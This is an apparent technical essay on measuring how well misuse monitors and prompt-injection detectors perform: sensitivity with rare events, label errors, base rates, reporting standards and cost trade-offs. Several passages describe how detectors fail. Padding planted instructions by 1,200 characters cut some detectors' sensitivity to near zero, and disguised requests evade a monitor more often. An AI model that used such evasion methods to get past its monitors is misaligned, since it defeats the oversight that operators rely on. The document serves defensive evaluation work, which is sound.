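The alerts alone don't show how many events the detector missed, so we can't calculate sensitivity from them. The same 1,094 alerts are consistent with a sensitivity of 95% if the detector missed 5 events, or 9.5% if it missed 905.

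Checking a modest random sample of unflagged sessions does little to narrow the estimate of the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 98,906 unflagged sessions and find no misses. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged sessions, or about 297, could still be harmful, so sensitivity could be as low as 95/(95 + 297), or 24%. Reviewers would probably find no misses even though the monitor actually has 5, because a sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

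To show in this way that sensitivity is at least 90%, reviewers would have to read roughly 24,000 unflagged sessions without finding a miss. A sample of that size has about a three in four chance of including at least one of the 5 misses, so the attempt would probably fail.

### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers can do better by reading more sessions from the groups where they expect misses. Most monitors produce a score, and many misses probably have scores just below the threshold. Reviewers can therefore read a large share of those sessions and a small share of the rest, as long as they weight the results to undo the unequal sampling. The estimated number of misses is

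$$\hat M = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\, m_h$$

where group *h* contains N sessions, of which the reviewers read n and found m misses. Leaving out the weights inflates sensitivity, as it did in Chen's balanced hospital sample.

Suppose that 2,000 unflagged sessions score just below the running monitor's threshold and contain 4 of its 5 misses. Reviewers read 1,000 of them and find 2 misses, each of which counts as 2. They also read 1,000 of the 96,906 lower-scoring sessions and find none. They therefore estimate 4 misses and a sensitivity of 96%.

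The method works on average, but the low-scoring group still makes the estimate uncertain. Reviewers found no misses in 1,000 sessions from that group, but the whole group could still contain about 290 misses, so sensitivity could be as low as 24%. If they had happened to find the one miss there, it would have counted as 97, and the estimate would have dropped to 48%. Reviewers can narrow this range only by reading far more low-scoring sessions or by assuming that such sessions are almost never harmful. That assumption is least safe for new kinds of misuse, which a monitor may not detect.

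Wang and colleagues build on *subset simulation*, which extends sampling by score. It finds the most suspicious tenth of a set of cases, generates more cases like them, and repeats this with the new cases. Multiplying the shares gives the probability of the final, very rare group. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, this takes about 100,000 samples instead of ten million. But it requires a way to generate new cases, so a company can't apply it to a fixed log of past sessions. The score must also rise as cases get closer to the event, and it doesn't when the detector gives a missed event a very low score.

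An operator can also look for events that were discovered without the monitor, for example through complaints from victims. If complaints reveal 40 harmful sessions and the monitor had flagged 36 of them, its sensitivity on those sessions is 90%. That figure may be too high for other harmful sessions if the ones people complain about are unusually easy to detect. People are more likely to complain about misuse that harms an identifiable person than about someone quietly collecting instructions for a weapon.

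### When the reference labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that reviewers can tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. Suppose they recognise every harmful session but wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. Among 100,000 sessions with a base rate of 0.1%, they would mark the 100 harmful sessions and about 500 harmless ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 harmful sessions, so it would appear to have caught 100 of about 600 events, a sensitivity of 0.17.

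The running monitor would get the same score. It flags 95 of the harmful sessions and, if its errors are independent of the reviewers', about 5 of the 500 they wrongly marked as harmful, which again makes 100 of 600. So these labels make both detectors look terrible and hide the difference in their sensitivity.

The same labelling error would be hard to notice on a balanced test set. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions, reviewers would mislabel only 2 or 3, and the perfect detector's apparent sensitivity would be above 0.99. Accurate labelling on a balanced set is therefore not enough reason to trust reviewers' labels on live traffic.

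Overlooking events distorts the scores less. If reviewers missed 10 of the 100 harmful sessions and made no other mistakes, the perfect detector would appear to raise 10 false alarms. Its apparent precision would be 90%, and its apparent sensitivity would still be 100%.

One remedy is to have a second reviewer check every session marked harmful, which means rereading about 600 sessions instead of 100,000. If the second reviewer also marks 0.5% of harmless sessions as harmful, and the two reviewers' errors are independent, only 2 or 3 harmless sessions stay marked harmful and the perfect detector's apparent sensitivity rises to about 0.98. But human reviewers probably make mistakes on the same sessions, just as two automated checks do, so the real improvement would be smaller.

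Reviewers can also make a detector look better than it is if they see its verdict and defer to it. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort reports of AI security incidents into categories, then had a person label 1,200 of the reports. To reduce the risk of deference, the reviewer recorded a judgement from the text alone before seeing the models' votes. The reviewer made the final decision after seeing the votes, so the models may still have influenced it.

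### Agreement between labellers on rare labels

When the correct labels are unknown, developers often measure how well two labellers agree, but rare labels make that hard to measure too. Piccioli and colleagues had two tax-law experts rate a language model's summaries of 28 legal issues on several five-point scales. Nearly all of the ratings were high, and the experts gave identical ratings 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the scale. Yet Cohen's kappa was close to zero or negative on most scales, and clearly positive only on the two where ratings varied appreciably. One of these, on how general the statement of the issue should be, had the lowest exact agreement (64%) but a kappa of 0.40 or 0.48, depending on the weighting.

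Researchers have long disputed whether this is a fault in kappa, but with so few low ratings the coefficient would be unreliable in any case. Suppose each of two experts gives a low rating to 2 of 28 items. If they choose different items, they agree on 24 of 28 and kappa is −0.08, which is worse than chance. If they share one of the items, they agree on 26 and kappa is 0.46, which Landis and Koch would call moderate agreement.

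Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Exposía*. Two instructors independently graded students' reviews of each other's research proposals. One part of the grading scheme allowed a bonus for unusual strengths and a deduction for major problems, but the instructors rarely used either. Raw agreement on this part, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.98. Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance, was −0.01. Averaged over all parts of the scheme, raw agreement was 0.89 and alpha was 0.13.

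Zyska and colleagues consider raw agreement the most informative figure when one label is very common. That may be reasonable for grading, where most marks are routine, but raw agreement would be a poor guide for labelling misuse, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor score for detectors. There were too few exceptional marks to tell from the negative alpha whether the instructors are bad at recognising exceptional reviews.

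The best solution is to collect more cases in which at least one labeller uses the rare label. For a misuse monitor, two people can label all flagged sessions, or a large sample of them, along with some unflagged ones, and count how often both marked the same session as harmful. If they want a figure for all traffic, they need to give the unflagged sessions more weight, because a smaller share of those was labelled.

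### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Operators often want to know how common misuse is, and the flag rate seems to offer a way of finding out without labels. In the notation used earlier, the flag rate is q = πs + (1 − π)f. Solving for the base rate gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example it gives (0.01094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the true base rate.

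But the numerator is the small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. In the table, the flag rate stays at 1.094% and the sensitivity at 0.95.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.31% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate either doubles the estimated base rate or makes it negative. If developers tested the detector on 10,000 harmless sessions and counted 100 false alarms, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would be about 0.82% to 1.2%. The base rate could then be anything from zero to 0.29%. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. If the detector caught 19 of 20 real events, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 0.76 to 0.99, and moving from the bottom of that range to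 the top changes the estimated base rate only from 0.13% to 0.10%.

Using the formula to estimate this monitor's base rate to within 20% would take more than a million labelled harmless sessions, even if everything else were known exactly. Labelling about 96,000 random sessions and counting the harmful ones would be equally precise, so the formula would not be worth using.

The estimate works well when events are more common than false alarms. Piccioli's filter flagged 13.6% of citations, and the 95% interval for its false positive rate is 1.1% to 5.3%. Across that range, the estimated share of made-up citations falls only from 13.6% to 9.4%.

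### Correcting counts with precision instead

If reviewers can read some current alerts, they can avoid the subtraction. Multiplying the flag rate by precision gives the share of sessions that are both harmful and flagged. Dividing by sensitivity then adds the harmful sessions that the monitor missed:

$$\hat\pi = q \times \frac{\text{precision}}{s}$$

Suppose reviewers read 300 random alerts from the running monitor and find 26 harmful sessions. The interval for precision is 6% to 12%, so if sensitivity is 0.95, the base rate is between about 0.07% and 0.14%. This range is much narrower than the zero to 0.29% obtained by labelling 10,000 harmless sessions, and reading 300 alerts takes much less work.

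Wang and colleagues use this formula to estimate how often *jailbreaks* succeed when a small fraction of users attempt them. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true error could be much larger. For another style of attack, they measured precision and sensitivity again on labelled data before applying the formula.

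Precision depends on the base rate, so the formula needs a precision measured on the same traffic as the flag rate. If harmful sessions became ten times rarer in the running example, the flag rate would fall only from 1.094% to 1.009%. Using the old precision would then give an estimated base rate of 0.092%, when the true value was 0.01%.

Lambros and Wilson applied a more elaborate correction to incident reports, to check an expert ranking of security risks against 6,639 labelled incidents. The ranking came from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. The language models' precision ranged from 93% for incidents labelled as prompt injection to 13% for those labelled as weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings, so a raw count of the latter would be mostly false positives.

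Lambros and Wilson's statistical model treats each category's precision and sensitivity as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the final ranking. Low precision should reduce a count and low sensitivity should increase it, so their remark that low precision leads to large upward corrections seems to be a slip.

One category had only a single checked label, so the 90% interval for its precision runs from 3% to 78%. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no direct measurement of sensitivity for incidents from a database of AI harms, and assumed a value of around 1%. Dividing a count by a sensitivity of 1% multiplies it by 100, so the assumption can affect the corrected count more than the data do. In the final ranking, most categories' intervals cover ten or more places. These wide intervals fairly reflect the evidence, and a single corrected count for each category would have hidden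 the uncertainty.

This kind of correction cannot recover a category that a classifier never uses. The classifier behind the ranking gave every incident one of the 20 labels, although about 38% of the incidents in the human-checked set fit none of them. Similarly, if a misuse monitor never flags a certain kind of misuse, its count for that kind is zero, and dividing zero by a small sensitivity still gives zero.

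### Staged events and real ones

Developers can stage events when real ones are scarce, for example by asking testers to attempt misuse or by planting instructions for an agent to obey. A thousand staged events give a narrow confidence interval for sensitivity to those events, but real ones may be different. Doctors call this problem a *spectrum effect*. A test can perform very well on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers, then do much worse on the mild and ambiguous cases common in an ordinary clinic.

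Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of events, just as the false positive rate depends on the share of hard negatives. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of blunt requests for malware and 60% of disguised ones. If 90% of the staged requests are blunt, its measured sensitivity is 95%. If half of the real requests are disguised, its sensitivity in use is about 80%.

In Piccioli's data, for example, 20 of the 31 made-up citations were to legal principles. The filter checks these against a list of 182 recognised principles, and it caught all 20. It caught 9 of the other 11, or 82%, with an interval from 52% to 95%. The overall sensitivity of 94% therefore depends heavily on one type of error that was easy to catch. The filter might well be less sensitive in an area of law where judges cite fewer general principles.

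Staged events can also share superficial features that real ones lack. In the AgentDojo benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues found that at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. A rule that searched for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. Real attackers could use any wording, so a detector that had learned the phrases might miss nearly all of their attacks. The word-frequency model may have had a similar problem, since it caught 76% of attacks on AgentDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, but flagged none of the 2,294 hijacked sessions in AgentDojo.

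Attackers may also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had learned that tool outputs tend to be shorter in attacked sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, sensitivity fell from 77% to 3% for the better logistic regression and from 68% to zero for the neural network that reads the sequence of tools. They didn't test whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent, so a real attacker might find this method harder to use. But it is a small change, and a confidence interval calculated from the original attacks would not have accounted for its effect on sensitivity.

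Real events taken from the monitor's own alerts can't replace staged ones for measuring sensitivity, because the monitor flagged all of them and its sensitivity on that set is 100% by construction. Real events from other sources, such as complaints and outside investigations, are much more informative, even if there are only a few. If a monitor catches 95% of 1,000 staged events but only 12 of 20 real ones found independently, the interval for its sensitivity to real events of that kind is about 39% to 78%. The staged result is clearly too optimistic, even if its interval is narrow.

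## What should an evaluation report give alongside sensitivity?

A report should give at least the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, the kinds of cases tested, and the precision and number of alerts to expect at realistic base rates. Sensitivity and kappa alone are not enough because kappa depends on the base rate of the test set, so very different monitors can have a sensitivity of 95% and a kappa of 0.16.

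| Base rate in the test set | False positive rate that fits both figures | False alarms at that rate on 99,900 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | about 79,000 |
| 1% | 9% | about 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | about 100 |

Only the third row describes the running monitor. Anyone who knows the base rate can identify the right row, so a report that gives kappa should always state the base rate of the data used to calculate it.

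### A minimum report

Each item below comes with the main reason for including it.

1. What counts as an event, and the unit counted. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tests how well AI models can check a coding agent's actions against 23 rules. If each rule wrongly fired on 1% of clean actions, and the errors were independent, about 21% of clean actions would set off at least one rule. The paper therefore reports unnecessary interruptions per action as well as errors per rule.

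2. The four counts. Readers can calculate any score for a yes-or-no detector from these, and can check the published scores for mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of diagnostic software, tried to rebuild missing counts from other figures, but many studies had published too little.

3. Sensitivity for each type of event. The mix of types in live traffic will probably differ from the mix in the test.

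4. The false positive rate for each source of harmless cases, with enough digits. If a report rounds the running monitor's specificity to "99%", the true value could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, and precision anywhere from 6% to 16%.

5. Intervals for both rates, and what they treat as independent. Baygin and colleagues construct a test with 700 recordings from 10 people and an accuracy of 0.857. The 95% interval is 0.829 to 0.881 if the recordings are independent, but 0.677 to 0.916 if one resamples whole people.

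6. Precision and alerts per 1,000 cases at several stated base rates. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, one detector has a precision of 57% at a base rate of 1%. A combination of several detectors has only 13%, because its false positive rate is more than nine times as high.

7. The threshold, and how the developers chose it. A threshold tuned on the test set makes the results look too good. The version of the model and prompt belongs here too, since changing either can change the error rates at the same threshold.

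8. The source of the labels. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that filters alerts about passwords and keys left in code. A developer may close such an alert after replacing the key, or just to unblock other work, so a closed alert isn't necessarily a false one.

The report should also say how it handled cases without a usable label or answer. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* leaves out the 1.5% of labels in its main test that are unknown or excluded, and counts a failed model call as a miss when the action was hazardous. Both choices are reasonable, but different ones would change the scores.

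### The report for the running example

The counts in this table come from the running example. The definition of an event, the breakdowns by type, the threshold and the labelling details are invented to show what a complete report looks like.

| Item | Running monitor |
|---|---|
| Event | A session in which the user seeks help to attack someone with malware or poison, whether or not the system gives it |
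| Unit | One session |
| Counts | 95 true alerts, 5 misses, 999 false alarms, 98,901 correct silences |
| Sensitivity | 95% (95% interval 89% to 98%) |
| Sensitivity, plainly worded requests | 79 of 80, or 99% (93% to 100%) |
| Sensitivity, disguised requests | 16 of 20, or 80% (58% to 92%) |
| False positive rate | 1.00% (0.94% to 1.06%) |
| False positive rate, medical and security work | 500 of 4,995, or 10.0% (9.2% to 10.9%) |
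| False positive rate, all other harmless sessions | 499 of 94,905, or 0.53% (0.48% to 0.57%) |
| At a base rate of 1% | Precision 49% (47% to 51%), 19.4 alerts per 1,000 sessions |
| At a base rate of 0.1% | Precision 8.7% (8.1% to 9.3%), 10.9 alerts per 1,000 |
| At a base rate of 0.01% | Precision 0.94% (0.87% to 1.01%), 10.1 alerts per 1,000 |
| Threshold | 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, set on 20,000 separate harmless sessions for a false positive rate of 1% |
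| Labels | Two people read every session without seeing the monitor's flags. Both marked 88 sessions harmful and only one marked another 24, of which a third person accepted 12 |
| Kappa | 0.16 at a base rate of 0.1% |

With these details, an operator can find and act on two problems that a sensitivity of 95% and a kappa of 0.16 would not reveal. Half of the false alarms come from the 5% of harmless sessions that involve medical or security work, so a second check on those sessions could remove many of them. The interval for disguised requests is very wide, so the next test should include more of them.

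### Do published error rates help misusers?

The overall rates seem fairly safe to publish, although companies may worry that a table like this could help misusers avoid detection. Someone who learns that a monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions still doesn't know how to make their own session one of the 5% it misses, and may be deterred from trying.

The breakdown by type of event is riskier to publish, because it shows that disguising a request helps it get past the monitor. A company could publish broad categories and give the finer ones, with examples, to outside auditors. Withholding the false positive rate is harder to justify, since harmless users have an interest in knowing how often the monitor flags them. Even that rate could hint at where the monitor is weak if the company listed it for very narrow subjects, although a low rate on a subject doesn't mean the monitor misses misuse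 there.

Abbasi and colleagues faced a similar choice when they found that padding the planted instructions hides attacks from some detectors. They published the finding so that evaluators would test for it, and argued that attackers already control the length of what they plant. They released no attack material beyond a description of the method. This approach seems right for simple research detectors, but a company with a live monitor might reasonably fix such a weakness before describing it.

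### What if nobody knows the base rate?

When the base rate is unknown, it is better to give precision at several base rates than to leave it out. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deepfakes and other deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

Some useful figures hardly depend on the base rate. The running monitor raises 10 to 20 alerts per 1,000 sessions at any base rate up to 1%, because most alerts in that range are false. A manager can therefore plan the review team without knowing exactly how common misuse is.

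A report can also turn the question round and state the base rate at which half the alerts would be true. From the odds form of Bayes' rule, that is

$$\frac{f}{s+f} = \frac{0.01}{0.95 + 0.01} \approx 1.04\%$$

where f is the false positive rate and s the sensitivity. An operator who is confident that fewer than one session in a hundred is harmful then knows that most alerts will be false.

A report that gives several base rates still shouldn't reuse a precision figure from another test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which deals with datasets that researchers build by keeping whatever a detector flags, says that precision measured at one base rate must not be applied to another. It also recommends reporting the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate alongside precision, because precision alone doesn't show which of them has changed.

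Operators can sometimes raise the base rate by checking fewer cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only at high-value decision points, such as large money transfers. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 sessions in the running example involve a risky tool, including 80 of the 100 harmful sessions. If the monitor reads only those 10,000 sessions and its error rates stay the same, it raises 76 true alerts and 99 false ones, so precision is 43%. But it misses 24 harmful sessions instead of 5.

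### How bad must a miss be?

Whether a precision of 8.7% is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. With base rate π, the expected cost per session is

$$\text{expected cost} = \pi(1-s)\,C_M + (1-\pi)f\,C_F$$

A monitor that never flags anything misses every event, so its expected cost is $\pi C_M$. A real monitor is better than a silent one if

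$$\frac{C_M}{C_F} > \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s} = \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per true alert. For the running monitor it is 999/95, or about 10.5, so the monitor is worth having, despite its low precision, if a miss is more than 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring a precision of 50% amounts to assuming that a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

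The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. If people review each alert for five minutes, they spend about 58 minutes for every harmful session the monitor finds. Few people would think an hour too long to spend finding somebody who is planning a poisoning. Automatic bans based on the same flags would be much harder to defend.

The formula also assumes that a true alert prevents all the harm. If reviewers read sessions after they have ended and can prevent only half the harm, a miss would have to be about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

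A monitor can be better than a silent one and still have a poorly chosen threshold. With the normally distributed scores assumed earlier, a stricter threshold would catch 81 of the 100 harmful sessions and raise 100 false alarms. The table gives the total loss on the 100,000 sessions, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of one miss | Silent monitor | Running monitor | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
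| 5 false alarms | 500 | 1,024 | 195 |
| 20 false alarms | 2,000 | 1,099 | 480 |
| 100 false alarms | 10,000 | 1,499 | 2,000 |

At a cost of 20, the running monitor is clearly worth having, but the stricter threshold is better. At a cost of 5, the present threshold makes the monitor worse than having none, but the stricter threshold does not.

The formula can help even if the base rate is uncertain. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms should prefer the monitor to no monitor unless fewer than about one session in 9,500 is harmful.

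Some teams find it easier to set a limit on misses than to give them a numerical weight. GitHub aimed to improve its filter's precision and treated sensitivity as a safety constraint, so a change could go forward only if any drop in sensitivity stayed within a limit fixed in advance. The filter removed 95% of false positives on the team's offline dataset and stayed within the limit. GitHub doesn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off. A 95% cut would leave the running monitor with about 50 false alarms. Its precision would then be 66% if it still caught 95 events, but 55% if it caught only 60.

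### Which scores suit which use?

| Use | Scores to look at first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | Precision at the live base rate, and the false positive rate per user | Every false alarm harms an innocent person |
| Human review | Sensitivity at the number of alerts the team can read | Reviewers' time limits how low the threshold can go |
| Estimating how common misuse is | Precision on current alerts, and sensitivity, both with intervals | The estimate is the flag rate times precision, divided by sensitivity |
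| Comparing detectors | Sensitivity at the same low false positive rate, or expected cost at a stated base rate and cost ratio | All the detectors then face the same limits |

Baygin and colleagues give similar advice in a table for machine learning in general. For screening, where misses are serious, they prioritize sensitivity at a threshold fixed in advance. For confirming cases, where false alarms are serious, they choose precision at the base rate of the target population. They list kappa only for agreement between raters, reported with the label frequencies. They also suggest the Matthews correlation or balanced accuracy for overall decisions on unbalanced data, but for monitors both have the weaknesses described earlier.

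A leaderboard that needs a single number for ranking can use expected cost, with its assumptions stated. Kappa doesn't distinguish the running monitor from the cautious one, which has 91 misses and one false alarm. By expected cost, the cautious monitor is better if a miss is less than about 11.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the running monitor is better if the ratio is higher. If the leaderboard also publishes the four counts, readers can redo the ranking with their own cost ratio and base rate.

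*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* summarises each model by Youden's J and also reports separately how often it interrupts clean actions and how often it misses hazardous ones. The two rates are more useful than J for deciding whether to install such a gate. However, the paper's main test has only 252 clean actions, so a model that interrupted none of them could still have a true interruption rate of about 1.2%.

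### How the list compares with existing guidance

Medicine has had a reporting standard for diagnostic tests since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), is a checklist of 30 items. The table compares the minimum report above with this checklist and with the seven recommendations at the end of Abbasi and colleagues' study of hijacked agents.

| Minimum report | STARD 2015 | Abbasi and colleagues |
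|---|---|---|
| Event and unit | Definition of a positive reference result | How unsuccessful attacks are labelled |
| Four counts | Yes | Not requested |
| Sensitivity by type of event | Spread of severity among the ill | Yes |
| False positive rate by source | Spread of other diagnoses among the rest | Yes |
| Intervals | Yes | Yes |
| Precision at several base rates | Not requested | Yes, for example from 1% to 10% |
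| Alerts per 1,000 cases | Not requested | Not requested, though the study reports them |
| Threshold | Yes, and whether it was fixed in advance | Yes, fixed without test data |
| Source of labels | Yes, and whether the labellers saw the test result | Not requested |

Evaluators of monitors should also follow STARD by reporting the test's intended use and how they handled unclear results, such as Claude's refusals to answer on AgentDojo. Readers need to know the intended use to judge how serious the test's errors are. STARD-AI, an extension for AI-based tests, adds items on the origin of the data, how people annotated it, and evaluation on outside data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

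The other recommendations by Abbasi and colleagues concern whether error rates will hold on new traffic. They ask evaluators to report how many of the agent's tools the detector saw in training, and to include a test with many new tools. They also want a simple text-based detector as a baseline, to show whether superficial wording is enough to identify the attacks. If a detector fails on a second benchmark, they recommend retraining and testing it within that benchmark to find out whether its features could work there. They also recommend testing ready-made monitors under the monitors' own released decision rules. These are good additions for anyone claiming that a detector will work outside its test set. But the base rates of 1% to 10% are probably too high for serious misuse, and the lower end reflects the size of the study's test pool.

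A checklist doesn't guarantee complete reports. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five reported following STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found studies reported an average of just 1.4 more items after the 2003 version.

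Standards bodies and AI safety institutes have published a good deal on evaluating AI, but apparently no reporting list for monitors. NIST, the US standards agency, has covered neighbouring ground:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide to benchmark tests of language models, on which the agency took comments until March 2026.
- NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately, which supports the demand for intervals.
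- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a general four-stage method that each organisation adapts to its own aims.

The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover testing safeguards or interpreting results. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is more relevant because it sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan for evaluating measures that stop people from getting harmful help from AI systems.

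ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO, 2022), an older standard for classifiers of every kind, may be the most directly applicable one. ISO, the international standards organisation, confirmed it in 2025 but has marked it for revision. Its clause on reporting takes up less than a page, judging by the table of contents, so the revision would be a good time to ask for the four counts and for precision at stated base rates.
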